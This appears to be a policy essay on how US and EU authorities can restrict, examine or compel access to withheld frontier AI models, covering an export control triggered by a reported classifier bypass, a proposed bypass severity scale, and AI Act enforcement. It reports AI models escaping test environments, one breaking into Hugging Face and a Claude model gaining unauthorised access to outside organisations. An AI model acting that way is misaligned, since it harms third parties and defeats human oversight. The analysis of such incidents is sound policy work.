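Anthropic's main reply was that weaker models could do the same things. On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws in the demonstration as minor and previously known. Anthropic's later tests confirmed that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic argued that recalling models for such narrow bypasses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every leading lab.

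Anthropic had privately shown the Amazon paper to Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee to the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the researchers had used code with flaws that were already public or that they had planted. She added that the requests that worked were for ordinary defensive programming, and that people had to do several further steps by hand. She argued that a model unable to help with such requests would be worse at repairing software. The new classifier partly supported her argument, because it blocked the technique but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

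The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration did no harm, but weaker evidence about how much of Fable's ability the bypass unlocked. If the flaws were easy enough for Haiku to exploit, a stronger model would do no better on them, however much of its ability was unlocked. A more informative test would use the same technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can exploit, and compare Fable's results with those of Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to such models, but its published account describes only the comparison on Amazon's examples.

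The government published even less. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. At a House committee hearing that S&P Global (2026) reported in July, he would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the directive. He said it followed from the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such assessments were CAISI's job.

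That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report that CAISI's researchers considered even the old safeguards extraordinarily strong. The researchers may have reached this view only after the directive, or the department may have thought that strong safeguards were still not enough for such a capable model. Outsiders would need to read the assessment to know.

Some people suspected a political motive. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export control. Rozenshtein also notes reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. But within two weeks OpenAI, under pressure from the same administration, had limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. This makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic was the only reason for the export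 control, though OpenAI received a request rather than a legal order like the one Anthropic received.

Kessler said other departments had conducted no formal review and that the law did not require one. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making important policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. When another member asked what would make the next lab come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A lab would have good reason to consider those tools when deciding whether to join the scheme of 2 June.

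### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China.

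Export law covers technology as well as goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a French engineer in San Francisco a copy of a controlled model's weights, it would probably be exporting them to France. It is much less clear whether Anthropic would be exporting anything if the engineer only asked the model a question and read the answer.

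Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model is probably not a release. The user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and in 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to a technology alone is not a release. The bureau has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. The government would probably respond that repeated access could transfer much of the technology through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled programs, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from them, so the possibility of laborious copying has not been enough before.

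Rozenshtein considers a different argument, that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks, so a working exploit might qualify. The argument would better support a ban on exporting exploits than a ban that also stops a Canadian from using Fable for harmless tasks such as planning a holiday. The Harvard essay adds that the letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

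The letter covered foreign nationals from every country, but one provision the department cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a specified set of countries, including Russia and China. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought existing law did not clearly cover such use, but he still considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

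The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable's answers are information that the government may not restrict in this way. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave a court little to decide. In their letter of 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026), members of Congress also called the directive a significant new application of export powers and questioned its consequences for American AI.

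If the theory is valid, the government has strong control over structured access, because a lab must either know every user's nationality or shut everyone out. Greenberg Traurig warned business customers that they too might have to find out which foreign employees could reach such a model, even indirectly through another program. The identity checks in the labs' trusted access programmes could make a future order easier to obey without a complete shutdown, but they would not help much with a model on general sale, such as Fable.

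### A severity scale for bypasses

Anthropic drew the lesson that companies and governments needed a shared way to judge how serious a bypass is. On 30 June it proposed scoring each one on four criteria. The first two concern what an attacker gains, and the last two how soon the bypass could become a practical problem. The proposal makes it possible to go through the Amazon report in rough terms:

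| Criterion | What earns a high score | The bypass in the Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Results far enough beyond existing tools to speed up even experts | Very low on the published examples, because weaker public models matched them |
| Breadth | One technique works for many different offensive tasks | Apparently low, since it found flaws and demonstrated one exploit |
| Ease of weaponisation | Little skilled work between the bypass and an attack | Probably low, given the manual steps that Moussouris describes |
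| Discoverability | Anyone can find the technique or look it up | Probably higher, because the requests were ordinary ones |

Only the first criterion explicitly compares the result with public tools, but it matters most, because a bypass that gives attackers nothing new is not much of a danger, even if it is easy to find. The June proposal did not explain how to combine the four scores, and simply adding them could make such a bypass look moderately serious. The later draft that Riegler and colleagues describe avoids this by giving zero to any bypass that a public tool can match. The Amazon bypass would score zero under that rule, provided that harder examples would have given the same result.

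A breadth score would also depend on how widely anyone had tested the technique. Amazon's researchers tried it on a limited set of code, so a low score might mean only that nobody had tested it more widely. The scale would be more reliable if it recorded how much testing each score was based on.

Anthropic began drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. These companies know a lot about bypasses, but several sell AI models and would benefit from a standard that rarely required them to withdraw one. Amazon also had a stake in Anthropic, whose safeguards it had broken. Anthropic invited other model providers to join and committed to working with the government on a common industry standard. It would still be better for a body such as CAISI to assign the scores in disputed cases, since Anthropic and the government each acted on its own reading of the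 same report in June.

Anthropic planned to use the scores to decide how quickly to respond. For the worst cases, such as a bypass that attackers were using to do devastating damage to power grids or banks, it promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It did not name a score at which it would withdraw a model, or one below which the government should leave a model on sale. The June dispute was about these thresholds, so a shared scale would have helped the two sides argue more clearly but would not have settled their disagreement.

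### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's powers are more explicit. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the office can use in sequence.

The office can first request documents and information from a developer. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union, it can evaluate the model itself. *Article 92* lets the European Commission appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then request safeguards or tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer promises to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise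 binding.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is an offence in itself. Under the American scheme of 2 June, by contrast, a lab can decline to hand over the model. The European Commission must also give its legal basis and reasons when it requests access, while Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave little of either.

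These powers are most useful to outsiders if they apply to withheld models, and the Commission evidently thinks they can. It had tried and failed for weeks to get access to Mythos Preview, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier then said that once the enforcement powers began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos, as quoted in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic agreed in June to share the model, before the Commission could compel access, though the approaching start of those powers may have contributed.

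The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has since begun testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had said which configuration of Mythos the agency had. The configuration matters because testing the model with its filters on would reveal little about why Anthropic had withheld it. The article adds that it was unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem.

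### The dispute over research

The first test of the Commission's powers concerns models that escaped during testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether the models ran in environments they could not escape.

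On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, published on 6 December).

The AI Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that this puts both incidents beyond the Commission's reach because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both views have some merit. Regulators have good reason to leave laboratory work alone, since a lab that faces a fine for every alarming test result may test less. But a model that breaks into another company's servers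 during a test harms people outside the laboratory, whether or not it is for sale yet.

GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model both took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, and the research model was responsible for much of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol became a commercial product, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so the exemption seems easier to apply to the research model.

The outcome will affect withheld models more than any others. If the exemption is broad, a lab can reduce the Commission's power over a model by keeping it entirely inside the company. Mythos 5 would be harder to shield this way because organisations outside Anthropic use it in their ordinary work. A broad exemption would therefore give regulators more access to a model that a lab shared with 200 partners than to one it considered too dangerous to share with anybody. The employees Axios interviewed in November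 said the strongest models inside the companies were already hard to control.

Even if the Commission has the authority, it may lack the staff. The Next Web reports that the AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36. Christoph cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also says few independent experts are qualified to evaluate the most advanced models.

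### American auditors and state laws

In September the US government tried another voluntary arrangement. Six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. They were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the White House published these, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

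| Deadline | What each company undertook to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own staff group to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance |

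The companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. They will also start a month before the standards are due. An auditor mainly checks whether a company has done what its rules require. No Anthropic rule required the company to withhold Mythos Preview in April, so an auditor would have had very little to check in that decision. The audits will therefore be much more useful for release decisions if the January standards specify what a model's safeguards must achieve before the company sells it.

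California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, the law firm Pillsbury notes in its account of the June order. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. New York's RAISE Act, signed later that year, requires large developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours.

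California's rule on internal use is the most relevant to withholding, because it can apply to a model with no customers. It gives the state information but no power to decide whether the company releases the model. Pillsbury also mentioned a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws, so the states' role may shrink.

### Who could order a lab to release a model

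The powers described here can mostly make a lab more cautious, and none is a power to make it less so:

| Source of power | Can it stop or limit a release? | Can officials examine a withheld model? | Can it force a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June | No | Yes, if the lab agrees | No |
| US export controls, as used in June | Yes, for foreign users, if the legal theory holds | Not by themselves | No |
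| EU AI Act | Yes | Probably, unless the research exemption applies | No |
| US accord of September | No | No, though an auditor might | No |
| California's law | No | No, but the state gets summaries of risk from internal use | No |

European guidance encourages some kinds of withholding. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* notes that the recommended ways to reduce serious risks include staging access, vetting users and keeping the model's weights private, which is close to what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A lab that withheld a model for commercial reasons could therefore cite the same guidance.

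There is a reasonable case for this imbalance. A lab that wrongly withholds a model can still release it later, but it can't take back weights it has published. A government that forced a company to sell a model the company thought dangerous would also share the blame for any attack that followed. And a company that expected such an order might stop telling officials about its strongest models.

The weak point in that case is that people harmed by withholding have nobody to complain to. A power to recall a model doesn't help a hospital that wants to use a withheld one to search its booking system for security flaws. Officials may also have reasons to keep the list of organizations with access short, as when the White House opposed expanding Project Glasswing while the National Security Agency was using the model.

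The order of 2 June also directs CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. But they can get a model only if the lab agrees to supply it.

A power to order access for individual applicants would probably do more good than a power to force a general release. A regulator could hear appeals from applicants the lab had refused, such as a bank supervisor, and decide which ones the lab must admit under the same security conditions as other members. The full model would still go only to vetted users, but the lab would have to defend its choice of them to somebody outside the company. The regulator would need enough technical knowledge to tell a good reason for refusal from a pretext.

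The Commission might already be able to review the case for withholding in a more limited way. If it evaluated a model like Mythos 5 with the filters off, it could compare the results with those of public models and say whether the gap was as large as the lab claimed. It could not order Anthropic to sell the unfiltered version to a German hospital, but the hospital could cite the finding when it applied for access.
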